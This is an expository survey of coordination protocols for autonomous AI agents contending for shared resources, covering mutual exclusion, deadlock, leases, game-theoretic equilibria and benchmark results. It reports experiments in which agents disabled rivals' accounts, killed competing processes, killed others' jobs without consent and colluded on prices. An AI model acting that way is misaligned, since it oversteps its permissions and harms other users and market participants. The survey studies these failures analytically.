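# Coordination protocols for resource claims among autonomous AI agents

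## Resource claims and what a protocol for them must do

AI agents are software systems, usually built on a language model, that choose and carry out actions by themselves over many steps. They book appointments, edit code and start computing jobs, often on calendars, code repositories and computers that other people's agents also use. Coordination protocols are the rules by which such agents share a limited resource when no authority allocates it. The problem predates AI agents. In 1994, Malone and Crowston counted the management of shared resources among the fundamental problems of coordination, and *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for capping what agents may consume, draws on their work.

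Suppose three agents, A, B and C, work for different owners, and each needs time tonight on a GPU, a type of processor used to train and run AI models. Two slots are free, both from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., and each has room for one job. A slot is worth $10 to A's owner, $7 to B's and $4 to C's, and a second slot is worth nothing to any of them. Each agent knows only its own figure. If two jobs start in the same slot, both crash, and each owner loses $1 in wasted work. Nobody is in charge of the slots, so the agents have to decide among themselves who gets them.

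*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., February 2025) described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare. By late 2026 they were part of ordinary products. Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in agents, opened its projects to whole teams in November. *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer* (Khandelwal) describes teammates' agents agreeing on the order of work when one person's feature reads from a database that another person is changing. Examples in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026), a study of agents that serve different users, include DoorDash's command-line tool, which lets several people's agents fill one food order; Slack Code, which brings agents into channels where a whole team works; and OpenAI's dots, personal assistants that can share a space with a user's teammates. Dots have come with the ChatGPT Plus subscription worldwide since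 2 December 2026 (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

### Claims, permissions and ownership

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for and answers to. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which presents a protocol for agents with different owners, defines a setting as multi-principal if at least two independent principals have an agent in it and none of them has authority over the others' agents. A single principal who owns all the agents can settle any dispute by deciding it, but independent principals have to reach an agreement, fix a policy beforehand or accept an arbiter. They also have less reason to believe what the other agents report, since those agents may be faulty or may gain by misreporting.

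A resource claim is an agent's assertion, by message or by action, that it may use a given amount of a resource for a given time. A can post "slot 1, ten to six" in a log that B and C read, or it can start its job without posting. Contention occurs when the claims on a resource exceed what it can serve, as with tonight's three claims on two slots. A protocol is a set of rules, known to all the agents beforehand, for how they may make claims and what happens under contention. For example, a protocol might give the slot to whoever posts first, or it might auction the slot.

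A permission, unlike a claim, settles what an agent may do regardless of what other agents are doing. Qian and colleagues give the example of two engineers, Alice and Bob, whose agents both have full edit access to the same repository. Alice's agent is fixing a bug in how log-in tokens expire, which involves two files. Bob's agent is meanwhile removing duplicated code from those two files and a third. Both agents stay within their permissions, but the result can still be a merge conflict (edits that the version-control software cannot combine), a silent overwrite or, worst of all, a merged program that looks plausible but whose parts don't work together. Tighter permissions would prevent this only if they kept changing with what the other agent was doing, which would make them claims.

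A task assignment also differs from a claim. If A's owner tells A to retrain a model tonight, A has a reason to want a slot but no standing against B. Within one organisation, assignments and claims often come together. *Agent Contracts* describes an orchestrating agent that has its own budget and assigns each task a share of it, so that the shares never add up to more than the whole. A property right is stronger than a claim. An owner may keep others from using a resource, sell it or lend it, and can rely on enforcement by, for example, a court, an operating system or a payment service. A claim without such enforcement holds only as far as other agents respect it, even when they have good information. In an experiment in *Global Coherence* (2026), agents that could see the exact balance of a shared budget still overspent it in four runs out of five.

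How much a claim takes away from others depends on the resource. A GPU slot is indivisible, so only one agent can hold it at a time. Network bandwidth is divisible, so many agents can use it at once, each more slowly, but crowding can still ruin it. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to get jobs through a system with finite bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They set up programs that polled the system 30 times a second, and in one run it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A budget of tokens, the fragments of text by which providers meter the use of a language model, is depletable. A GPU slot becomes free again, but spent tokens are gone. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) recounts an anecdote about a student who accidentally used up an entire course's supply. Taking turns therefore works well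 for slots but does little to protect a budget that the first agent can empty.

### Four guarantees

The most basic requirement of a protocol is to prevent conflicting use, so that the claims in force never exceed what the resource can serve. For a GPU slot, this means at most one job at a time, known as mutual exclusion; for a budget, it means that total spending stays under the cap. Progress means that when a slot is free and some agent needs it, some agent gets it before long. The classic obstacle to progress is deadlock, in which each agent holds something another needs and waits for something another holds. Fairness at least rules out starvation, where one agent waits indefinitely while others go ahead; a stronger version requires equal turns or equal chances. Efficient use means allocating the slots to maximize their total value, here by giving them to A and B for 10 + 7 = 17.

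No simple rule delivers all of this. Let the same three agents come back every night with the same needs:

| Rule | Who gets to run | Average total per night | What suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent starts at once, in a random slot | at most one agent | 3 | conflicting use |
| No agent starts until both others consent | nobody, if one agent fails to answer | 0 on such a night | progress |
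| The two highest values go first | always A and B | 17 | C starves |
| Strict rotation | each agent, two nights in three | 14 | efficient use |
| A and B run, but C takes B's slot every tenth night | A always, B mostly, C rarely | 16.7 | equal turns |

Under random starts, each agent has a one in four chance of getting a slot to itself and otherwise loses 1, so the group's expected total is 3. Rotation cycles through pairs worth 17, 14 and 11, for an average of 14. Equal turns therefore lower the total by 3 a night, a little under a fifth of the value, whereas keeping C from starving lowers it by only 0.3. How much fairness conflicts with efficiency depends largely on which kind of fairness people mean. Real agents face the same tension. Paliskara and colleagues studied agents sharing a computing budget and found that runs in which some agents killed or shrank others' jobs without consent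 usually ended with more total value than runs without such interference.

The guarantees also differ in what it takes to check them. A log of who ran where and when is enough to catch a double booking. Starvation shows up only over many nights. Efficient use depends on the values 10, 7 and 4, which are private to the agents. Under the rule that the highest values go first, C would do better to report 8 than its true value of 4.

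### Payoffs, strategies and equilibria

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, so we can use it to analyze whether an agent has reason to follow a rule. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent, here the value to its principal minus any loss from a crash. A strategy is a complete plan of what an agent will do in each situation it may face. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can raise its payoff by changing only its own strategy.

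Say that A has already taken slot 1, and B and C both have their eye on slot 2. Each can start or wait. With B's payoff first and C's second, the possible results are:

| | C waits | C starts |
|---|---|---|
| **B waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **B starts** | 7, 0 | −1, −1 |

B starting and C waiting is an equilibrium, because neither agent would do better by switching. C starting and B waiting is also an equilibrium, even though it yields 4 instead of 7, because B would lose 1 if it started too. In a third equilibrium, both agents choose at random, B starting with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.875. They then crash on seven nights in ten on average, and each agent's average payoff is zero, the same as if it never started.

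A stable equilibrium can still be a poor outcome, and there may be several equilibria, in which case the agents can't work out from the payoffs which one they are in. A rule from outside the payoffs can settle this. If agents B and C both know that the one whose name comes first alphabetically starts, B starts and C waits, and each has reason to follow the rule as long as the other does. A rule with this property is called a convention.

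### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether people want them to cooperate.

They call it miscoordination when agents share a clear objective but still fail to fit their actions together. Sharing an objective means ranking the outcomes identically, so two agents that both want the same prize do not share one, because each prefers a different winner. The GPU example meets this condition on a night when C has no job. A and B then have two slots, neither cares which one it gets, and both want to avoid a crash. There are enough slots for both, but if each picks one by tossing a coin, they crash half the time.

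Agents built on the same model may do worse than agents that choose by coin toss, because they tend to make the same choice. When Anthropic started 30 of them at the same moment on a joint programming project, 18 gave their branch, a separate line of work in the repository, the name "mvp-game-loop". Two agents that both default to the first slot on the list would crash every night. In other situations, agents need to make the same choice, and differences between them cause failures. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as drivers do in the US, and another to pull over to the left, as they do in India. Although each followed its own rule correctly, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the fine-tuning.

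Miscoordination is easy to fix when agents can communicate. If A announces "I take slot 1", that settles the claim, because A has no reason to lie and B has no reason to ignore the announcement. Hammond and colleagues expect more capable models to avoid much of this kind of failure. They are less hopeful about conflict, because it comes from the agents' goals, and more capable agents may do more harm in pursuing them.

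They define conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly different goals that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that some agent could be better off without making another worse off. This does not require hostility. If B and C both start in slot 2, the outcome is conflict, since either could have stepped back and left both better off. If B and C each take a slot and A gets nothing, the total is only 11, but this is not conflict, because A can gain only at another agent's expense. It becomes conflict if the agents can pay each other, because A could then buy C's slot for 5 and both would be better off.

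Claims invite conflict because they are often easy to make. Hammond and colleagues point out that an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest, while the restaurants look full to everyone else. Agents came into open conflict when Anthropic told three copies of one model to translate the same server program, each into a different programming language, without mentioning the other two copies. Over four hours the agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that found and killed competing processes. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent had first locked the others out. On this evidence, better models can reach a truce more often, but they are also quicker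 to use force when they choose it.

Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually secret and harmful to someone outside the arrangement. A and B could agree to renew each other's claims every evening before they lapse, leaving no free slot for C or any newcomer. A ban on conflicting use would not stop them. Agents readily collude when they benefit from it. Anthropic put three to eight agents into a market as competing sellers with identical costs, told each to maximise its own profit, and gave them a private channel. By the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still colluded by watching a public listings board and matching one another's prices to the penny. Agents could use a public log of claims on the GPU slots in the same way.

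## Exclusive use, deadlock and expiring claims

A public log can record that B and C both want the GPU tonight, but if their entries arrive within a second of each other, the log may not settle who goes first. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1960s for programs that run at the same time and need the same file or printer. Ricart and Agrawala (1981) studied it in *An Optimal Algorithm for Mutual Exclusion in Computer Networks* for computers that share no memory and can communicate only by sending messages. They use mutual exclusion and starvation in the usual sense, but their definition of deadlock also covers a single resource, when nobody is using it and nobody who has asked for it can ever get it.

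A protocol can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Mutual exclusion holds if no agent ever starts a job, and a protocol without deadlock can still starve an agent. Deadlock is easier to notice than starvation because it stops all work.

### Who asked first

Suppose only one GPU is free tonight, and A, B and C each need it for an hour. First come, first served would be a natural rule, but the agents may have no common record of who asked first, because their computers' clocks disagree and their messages take varying times to arrive.

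In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, Lamport (1978) ordered events by which could have influenced which, without using the time of day. One event happened before another if the same agent did both in that order, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. If no chain connects two events, neither counts as earlier.

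A logical clock is a counter that respects this order. Each agent raises its counter at every event and sends the current value with each message. When a message arrives with a higher value, the recipient moves its own counter past it. An event that happened before another therefore always has the lower number. A lower number doesn't prove that one event happened before another, since an agent's counter may be low because it has done little so far. If the agents break ties by name, they all agree on the order of any two requests.

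Lamport used such numbers to let computers take turns, with about 3(N − 1) messages per turn for N computers. Ricart and Agrawala reduced this to 2(N − 1). In their algorithm, an agent that wants the GPU gives its request a number one higher than any it has seen, sends the request to all the others and waits for all of them to reply. An agent that receives a request replies at once unless it is using the GPU or has an earlier request of its own, in which case it replies after finishing its own job.

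Here is their three-computer example, with our agents in it:

1. C numbers its request 1 and sends it to A and B.
2. Before the message arrives, B wants the GPU too. B hasn't seen any request yet, so it also picks 1.
3. B's request reaches A, which wants nothing at the moment and replies. It also reaches C, where it ties with C's own request. B comes first in the alphabet, so C replies. When C's request reaches B, B makes the same comparison and holds back its reply.
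4. Now A needs the GPU. It has seen a request numbered 1, so it picks 2. B and C both have lower numbers and hold back their replies.
5. C's request finally reaches A. Its 1 beats A's 2, so A replies.
6. B has replies from A and C and runs its job. When it finishes, it sends the replies it owes to A and C. C now has both of its replies and runs. Then C replies to A, which runs last.

Each turn took two requests and two replies, which is 2(N − 1) = 4 messages. With 100 agents, each turn would take 198. C asked first in real time but ran second, because C's request had not reached B when B made its own. A went last although its job is worth the most, because the algorithm does not use value to set the order.

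Two agents can't run at once. If A and B did, each must have received a reply from the other. If A replied before picking its own number, it had already seen B's and picked a higher one, so B would have held back its reply to A. If both picked their numbers before replying, they compared the same two requests and agreed on which was earlier, so only one of them would have replied. Deadlock would require a circle of agents in which each holds back its reply to the next because its own request is earlier. This is impossible because a request would have to be earlier than itself. Starvation can't happen either, because once every agent has seen A's request, all new requests get higher numbers. A may still wait a long time. With N agents, others can take up to 2(N − 1) turns before A if messages arrive in the order their senders sent them, and up to N(N + 1)/2 − 1 if they don't. For 100 agents,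 that is 198 turns or 5,049.

### What the proof takes for granted

These guarantees rest on assumptions that are reasonable for machines in one organisation and much less so for agents with different owners.

Every agent needs a list of all the others. A newcomer can't just start sending requests, because the others wouldn't wait for its reply before using the resource, and its low first number might put it ahead of agents that have waited for hours. Ricart and Agrawala have an existing member act as sponsor. The sponsor claims the resource, gives the newcomer its list of members, announces the newcomer to everyone and only then releases the resource. The newcomer must also find a high enough number before its first request. An owner can take several places in the queue by getting false identities onto the list.

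The agents must also follow the rules honestly. An agent that numbers every request 0 would win every comparison. Ricart and Agrawala suggest favouring high-priority machines by letting them increase their numbers in smaller steps, and a selfish agent could do the same for itself. It could also keep the GPU for as long as it liked, because the others can't tell whether it is withholding its reply or still running a long job.

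Finally, the protocol assumes that no agent crashes, because one unresponsive agent is enough to block all the others. The risk grows with the group. If each of 100 agents is reachable 99% of the time, independently of the rest, all of them are reachable at once only about 37% of the time. Ricart and Agrawala have a waiting machine probe those that have not replied. If a machine doesn't answer in time, the others remove it from the list and carry on as if it had replied. This works only if there is a known limit to how long a live machine can take to answer. Otherwise, the group may remove an agent that is merely slow and may still be running a job.

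### Deadlock over several resources

The example so far has involved only one GPU. When agents need several resources at once, each can hold one and wait forever for the next, even if every handover works correctly. *TraceFix* (2026), a method for checking and repairing agents' coordination protocols, includes test scenarios with this problem, such as a pharmaceutical laboratory whose agents share chromatography instruments and mass spectrometers. Coding agents can often avoid it by working on separate copies of the repository, but laboratory instruments can't be copied for each agent.

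The standard illustration of deadlock is the dining philosophers problem, which goes back to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both the left and the right fork to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, each waits for a neighbour to put down the right one, and nobody ever eats.

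In 1971, Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani identified four conditions that must all hold for such a deadlock. Removing any one of them is enough to prevent it:

| Condition | At the table | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Only one philosopher can use a fork at a time | Provide copies |
| Hold and wait | A philosopher keeps one fork while waiting for another | Take everything at once or nothing |
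| No preemption | Nobody can take a fork from its holder | Let claims expire |
| Circular wait | Each waits for the next, all the way round | Fix an order in which to take forks |

If all the resources are numbered and every agent takes those it needs in rising order, a waiting agent holds only resources with lower numbers than the one it waits for. If that resource's holder is also waiting, it must be waiting for a still higher number. The numbers keep rising along the chain of waiting agents, so the chain can never form a circle. At the table, with forks numbered 0 to 4, four philosophers take their left fork first, but the fifth sits between forks 4 and 0 and must start with fork 0, on the right. If a neighbour already has fork 0, the fifth philosopher waits empty-handed and leaves fork 4 for the other neighbour.

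Agents can follow the rule without exchanging messages, but they need to know in advance which resources they will use. If the order is "GPU before dataset" and B discovers halfway through editing a dataset that it needs a GPU, it has to give up the dataset and start over. Independent owners also have to agree on the numbering and on where new resources go in it. A trusted waiter could avoid both problems by handing over the last fork only if someone is then certain to finish eating, but St. Olaf College's *Solutions to the Dining Philosopher problem* warns that the waiter can become a bottleneck. A fixed order prevents deadlock but still allows starvation, because a philosopher never eats if a neighbour always reaches a free fork a little sooner.

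### Passing priority with the forks

When two philosophers want the same fork, one must give way. In 1984, Chandy and Misra pointed out in *The Drinking Philosophers Problem* that identical agents following the same deterministic rule can't decide which one. The rule must pick an agent by some property that the others lack, and agents in identical situations have no such property. They must either choose at random, for example by backing off for a random time, or rely on some difference between them. A permanent difference, such as a name, would settle every conflict in favour of the same agent. Chandy and Misra instead used a difference that changes as the forks pass between philosophers.

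In their scheme, each fork is either clean or dirty. Eating makes a fork dirty. A philosopher who isn't eating must clean a dirty fork and hand it over if a neighbour asks for it. A clean fork stays with its holder until the holder has eaten. All forks start out dirty, placed so that the order of priority among the philosophers contains no cycles.

Suppose each pair among A, B and C shares a fork, with priority in the order A, B, C. B starts with the fork it shares with A, and C starts with the other two. All three are hungry. A asks for both of its forks, which are dirty, so B and C clean them and send them. Meanwhile, B asks C for the fork they share and receives it clean. C may ask for it back, but B will keep it until it has eaten. Eating dirties A's two forks, so A must give them up when B and C ask. B now has two clean forks and eats, then C eats, then A again.

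An agent that has just eaten drops below all its neighbours in priority. This can't create a circle of priorities, because a new circle would have to include that agent, and it has priority over no one. Hungry agents therefore move up until they eat. Each agent decides using only the state of its own forks, so it doesn't need a list of all the others. But as in Ricart and Agrawala's algorithm, the agents must be honest and keep running. A neighbour that crashes while holding a clean fork never gives it back.

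### Claims that expire

Leases prevent a crashed holder from blocking a resource indefinitely. Gray and Cheriton (1989) defined a lease in *Leases* as a contract that gives its holder certain rights over property for a limited time. They designed it for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, nobody may change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer can't be reached, the server waits until the lease expires and then allows the change.

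The length of a lease is a compromise between idle time after a crash and the number of renewals. If agent A takes a GPU for eight hours at 10 p.m. and crashes five minutes later, the GPU is idle until 6 a.m. With one-minute leases, it is free again by 10:06 at the latest, but a full night's job requires 480 renewals. Short leases added little load for Gray and Cheriton's files. With ten-second leases, the traffic for keeping copies up to date was a tenth of what it was without leases, and the server's total load was within 5% of the load with leases that never expired.

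*LAP* (2026), a protocol through which AI agents operate laboratory instruments, uses leases in the same way. An agent requests an instrument for a set time and must renew before the time is up, or the instrument becomes free. Another agent that asks in the meantime gets a refusal that names the holder and gives the expiry time, so it can queue or try later. Expiry removes the "no preemption" condition for deadlock, because a holder that doesn't renew loses the resource. It doesn't prevent starvation, since a holder might renew forever. Gray and Cheriton's server guards against this by granting no new leases on a file while someone is waiting to change it.

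Expiry has a price, however. Suppose A and B both update a shared results file, and that reading the file, working out the change and writing it back takes A most of a minute:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 22:00:00 | A gets a 60-second lease and reads the file |
| 22:00:50 | A's process freezes |
| 22:01:00 | A's lease expires |
| 22:01:05 | B gets a lease and reads the file |
| 22:01:20 | B writes its update |
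| 22:02:00 | A's process resumes and writes its own update, based on the old file |

B's update is lost even though the lease service made no mistake. A can't tell from its own state that a minute has passed. Kleppmann (2016), in a critique of a widely used locking method, showed that checking the time just before writing doesn't fix this, because the freeze may come between the check and the write. The network can also delay the write. In one incident at GitHub, it held up messages for about 90 seconds. Gray and Cheriton noted that the server may also give the resource away while the holder still counts on having it, if the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow.

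Kleppmann's fix is the fencing token, a number that the lease service increases each time it grants the lease. A gets 33 and B gets 34, and each attaches its number to every request it sends to the file server. The server stores the highest number it has received and rejects any request with a lower one, so A's late write with 33 fails. Reads must carry the number too. Otherwise, A's write could arrive after B had read the file but before B wrote to it. The server would not yet have received 34, so it would accept A's write, and B would then overwrite A's change without having seen it.

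Redlock, the method that Kleppmann criticised, uses a group of independent servers, typically five, and grants a lease when a majority of them agree. He described a case in which one agent holds leases on servers 1, 2 and 3, the clock on server 3 jumps ahead, and a second agent gets leases on 3, 4 and 5, so both have a majority. Redlock's designer, Salvatore Sanfilippo, disputed how much this matters in practice, but according to antirez's *The Redlock Algorithm*, both accept that fencing tokens give stronger guarantees where the resource can check them.

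That last condition is the hard one to meet. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes Google's internal lock service, which can issue such numbers, and a file server needs little more than one extra if-statement to check them. But Chubby's locks are advisory, so a program that ignores them can still write to the file. Agents raise the same problem, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an expired lease lets the system reassign the work but does not show that the previous agent has stopped. The safeguard therefore has to be where the write happens. Some actions have no such place, because a server can reject an outdated write but can't recall an email or undo a chemical reaction.

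A lock also does not check whether an agent's request should be allowed. *LeaseGuard* (2026) presents a system that controls what privileged agents may do to running services, and compares the system's rules with a simple lock on each resource. The lock made agents take turns, but it let through the same destructive actions as having no lock, because it had no rule on whether a new agent may displace the one already using the resource.

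### Language models at the table

All these algorithms assume that each agent carries out fixed instructions. A language model chooses what to do at each step, so *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models as the philosophers. In the main tests, five copies of one model played for up to 30 steps. At each step, an agent could grab its left or right fork, release what it held, or wait. It saw only its own state and whether the two forks beside it were free. If two agents grabbed the same fork, the one with the lower number got it. After a meal, both forks went back on the table and the agent was hungry again. The prompt asked every agent to avoid deadlock, maximise the group's meals and share them fairly.

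| Agents | Episodes | Deadlock when all act at once | 95% interval | Meals per step | Deadlock when they act in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 11–47% | 0.446 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 34–74% | 0.455 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 48–86% | 0.437 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 59–88% | 0.271 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 74–97% | 0.146 | 0% |
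| Random moves | 30 | 13.3% | 5–30% | 0.303 | 0% |

When all agents acted at once, every model deadlocked more often than random play, although for GPT-5.2 the difference is within the margin of error. Chandy and Misra's explanation probably applies here, since copies of one model in identical situations tend to do the same thing and random players don't. In one game with three copies of GPT-5.2, two of them reasoned, almost word for word, "I'll follow a consistent order and pick up my right fork first". The third also picked up its right fork first, and the game deadlocked. They had part of the right solution, which is for all agents to follow the same ordering of the forks. But "right fork first" doesn't order the forks, because every fork is one agent's right fork and another's left.

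Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the set-up for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that failed most. Each variant ran for 20 episodes, except those with one round of messages or ten agents, which ran for 30. A fairness score of 1 means all agents ate equally often.

| Change for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Deadlock | Meals per step | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.146 | 0.830 |
| Goals removed from the prompt | 100% | 0 | 1.000 |
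| Memory of the last five steps | 90% | 0.272 | 0.756 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% | 0.141 | 0.882 |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 0% | 0.557 | 0.692 |
| Five rounds of messages before acting | 5% | 0.532 | 0.641 |
| Advice to predict the neighbours' moves | 5% | 0.585 | 0.623 |
| Advice to wait sometimes before grabbing | 0% | 0.275 | 0.512 |
| Ordering rule in the prompt | 0% | 0.733 | 0.409 |
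| Ten agents instead of five | 10% | 1.111 | 0.660 |

One round of messages did not reliably help the other models either, and GPT-5.2 went from 5 deadlocks in 20 episodes to 13. Broken promises can explain only part of this, because stated intentions matched actions 76.2% of the time, though the paper's first version, from February 2026, reported only 29% to 44%. Even honest announcements help little if every agent announces "left fork" and there is no time to reconsider. With three rounds, an agent can learn its neighbours' plans and change its own before anyone moves, but this takes four to five times as many model calls.

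The ordering rule eliminated deadlock and produced the most meals, but it scored worst on fairness because two of the five agents got no meals. The prompt told even-numbered agents to take their right fork first and odd-numbered agents their left. Agents 0 and 1 therefore always reached for the same fork first, as did agents 2 and 3, and the lower-numbered agent won every tie. Working through 30 steps by hand gives the five agents 6, 0, 10, 0 and 6 meals, which reproduces the 0.733 meals per step and the fairness score of 0.409.

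Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the deadlocks are a property of the protocol rather than a weakness of the models. The evidence for this is good in Gemini's case. Its deadlock rate fell from 90% to zero after one paragraph was added to its prompt, and memory made no detectable difference. But their results also show that the model matters, at least when the protocol leaves coordination to the agents. Under the same protocol, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes and Gemini in 90%, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Only Gemini got the fixes, so whether they would help GPT-5.2 or Claude is unknown. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

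Other details weaken the claim further. Zero deadlocks in 20 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, or about one night in six for agents that share a GPU every night. Episodes in which nothing moved for too long counted as deadlocks, even if the agents weren't waiting on each other in a circle. This explains Claude's 60% deadlock rate when acting in turn. Claude chose to wait in about 36% of its moves, compared with 11% for Gemini, so a different prompt might have been enough to fix this. The advice to predict the neighbours' moves also included a hint to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab at once, although Hasan and BusiReddyGari describe it as containing no coordination rule.

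They call the ordering rule "resource ordering", but it uses the agents' numbers, not the forks'. At this table, it still matches an ordering of the forks. If fork 0 is to the left of agent 0, fork 1 to the left of agent 1 and so on, each agent first takes whichever of its two forks comes earlier in the sequence 1, 3, 0, 2, 4. But the rule doesn't specify what an agent should do if it needs a GPU, a dataset and a build server. The experiment therefore shows that a fairly weak model can follow an explicit instruction about which fork to take, but not whether it could apply a general order to resources it hasn't seen before.

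In all 20 episodes, agents 1 and 3 followed a rule that gave them nothing. They shared a goal with the other agents and had been instructed to obey it. If they had worked for different owners who each wanted meals, they would have lost nothing by breaking the rule.

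## Taking turns without a referee

If the five philosophers had taken turns going first, each would have had a reason to follow the rule. Agents that know one another can take turns using just a list of names and a calendar. But somebody has to draw up the list, and agents that are alike and choose at the same moment have trouble even deciding who goes first.

### Two agents and one slot

Suppose agents A and B both want the same GPU slot every night, and each must either claim it or yield without seeing the other's choice. An agent's payoff is 1 if it alone claims the slot, 0 if it yields, and −c if both claim it.

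If nothing distinguishes the two agents, they will presumably use the same strategy, each claiming with some probability q. On average, A then gets (1 − q) − qc by claiming and 0 by yielding. A is willing to choose at random only if these payoffs are equal, so q = 1/(1 + c) and both agents expect 0. A higher collision penalty c makes them claim less often but doesn't raise their expected payoff. *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014) also analyses this game, but mistakenly gives 1/(1 + c) as the probability of yielding.

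With c = 1, the possibilities compare as follows:

| Rule | Nights on which the slot does useful work | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each claims with probability 1/2 (the equilibrium) | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Each claims with probability 1/4 | 37.5% | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| A always claims, B always yields | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| They alternate | 100% | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The second rule is the best that two agents can do if both choose at random in the same way, but it isn't stable, because each would gain by claiming more often. Alternation is stable because an agent that claims out of turn causes a collision and gets −1 that night instead of 0.

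Random claims waste even more slots in larger groups. If N agents each claim with probability 1/N, the chance that exactly one does is N × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N)^(N−1) = (1 − 1/N)^(N−1). This is 50% for two agents, 44% for three and 39% for ten, and it approaches 1/e, about 37%, as the group grows. In a large group, nobody claims the slot on about another 37% of nights, and at least two agents collide on the remaining 26%. Slotted ALOHA, a radio protocol whose devices transmit at random in fixed time slots, has the same limit.

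### Why identical agents collide

Choosing at random separates the agents on some nights, but a fixed rule never does if the agents and their situations are identical. Chandy and Misra relied on this limit of fixed rules. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) recounts that Dana Angluin proved it in 1980 for networks of computers without names.

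Language models usually have some randomness in their output, but independent randomness can't rule out collisions. If two agents choose independently among K targets, each picking target k with probability p_k, they collide with probability p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K², which is at least 1/K. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) derive this bound in *Theory of Scene* and point out that it holds for every model, shared prompt and temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). With eight targets, the probability of a collision is at least 1/8. The agents' chance of clearing all eight in four steps without a collision is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%.

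Random numbers are more useful if the agents announce them before they act. In Patil and colleagues' method, each agent draws a number and broadcasts it, and the numbers rank the agents for that step. They tested this with small trained neural networks, not language models. In a game that gave a reward only if two agents chose different actions, the ranked agents succeeded every time, while agents without any such randomness succeeded about half the time. In a combat game based on StarCraft, agents with ordinary random noise in place of the ranking never won.

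Giving agents different names may not be enough to stop them from claiming the same resource. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of Qwen3.5-35B collect eight balls in at most ten steps, where a ball counted only if exactly one agent picked it. At temperature 0, the pair failed every time, even when one agent was called Leader and the other Follower. The agents reached for the same ball, collided, and then both switched to the same next ball.

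Yuan and colleagues then compared ways of reasoning over 150 episodes each, always with the Leader and Follower labels in place. Agents that simply picked the most useful action succeeded in 41% of episodes, and agents that tried to predict each other succeeded in 73%. The best prompt reached 99% by having each agent work out how a team should divide the targets and then take the share that belonged to its role. The labels became useful once both agents had the same way of turning a label into a share of the work.

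### Conventions, signals and laws

A turn-taking rule can hold for several reasons. One is that it is a convention, which each agent has reason to follow as long as the others do. In the philosopher David Lewis's standard account from 1969, people also expect one another to follow the convention, and a different pattern would have worked as well. An example is "A on odd nights, B on even nights," which would work equally well in reverse.

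A correlated equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, adds a signal. A device draws an outcome at random and recommends an action to each agent, and no agent can gain by ignoring its recommendation while the others follow theirs. *Correlated Equilibrium*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses the usual example of a traffic light. A and B could use a coin that both can see. On heads, A claims and B yields. If B claimed anyway, it would get −c instead of 0, and if A yielded, it would get 0 instead of 1. The slot is never empty, and each agent averages 1/2.

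Social laws are restrictions that designers set in advance, within which each agent makes its own plans. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, studied such laws as a way for programs by different programmers to coexist, using mobile robots as their example. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, place the approach between full central control and none, and note that designers often have several useful laws to choose from.

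The theory of social laws assumed that agents obey. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that this is doubtful when each agent has a different designer, because obeying a law may be irrational for some of them. For example, a law that no job may run longer than four hours might leave everyone better off on average, but an agent whose job needs five hours gains by running on, even if all the others obey. The law is therefore not a convention, and it needs either obedient agents or enforcement. The rule about odd and even nights needs neither, because an agent that breaks it crashes its own job.

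The coin doesn't need enforcement either, but both agents must see the same coin and read heads the same way. That reading is a convention. If designers built it into their agents, it would also be a social law, and the agents would have reason to follow it.

### The first holder keeps it

Agents can also use an existing difference between them to settle a claim. In 1976, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker showed that animals can settle contests this way even if the difference is unrelated to who is stronger or who needs the prize more. One familiar rule is that the first holder keeps the resource. If each agent expects the other to follow this rule, the holder does better to insist and the newcomer does better to yield. The opposite rule, under which holders always yield, can be stable too, but then the resource would change hands whenever another agent asked for it.

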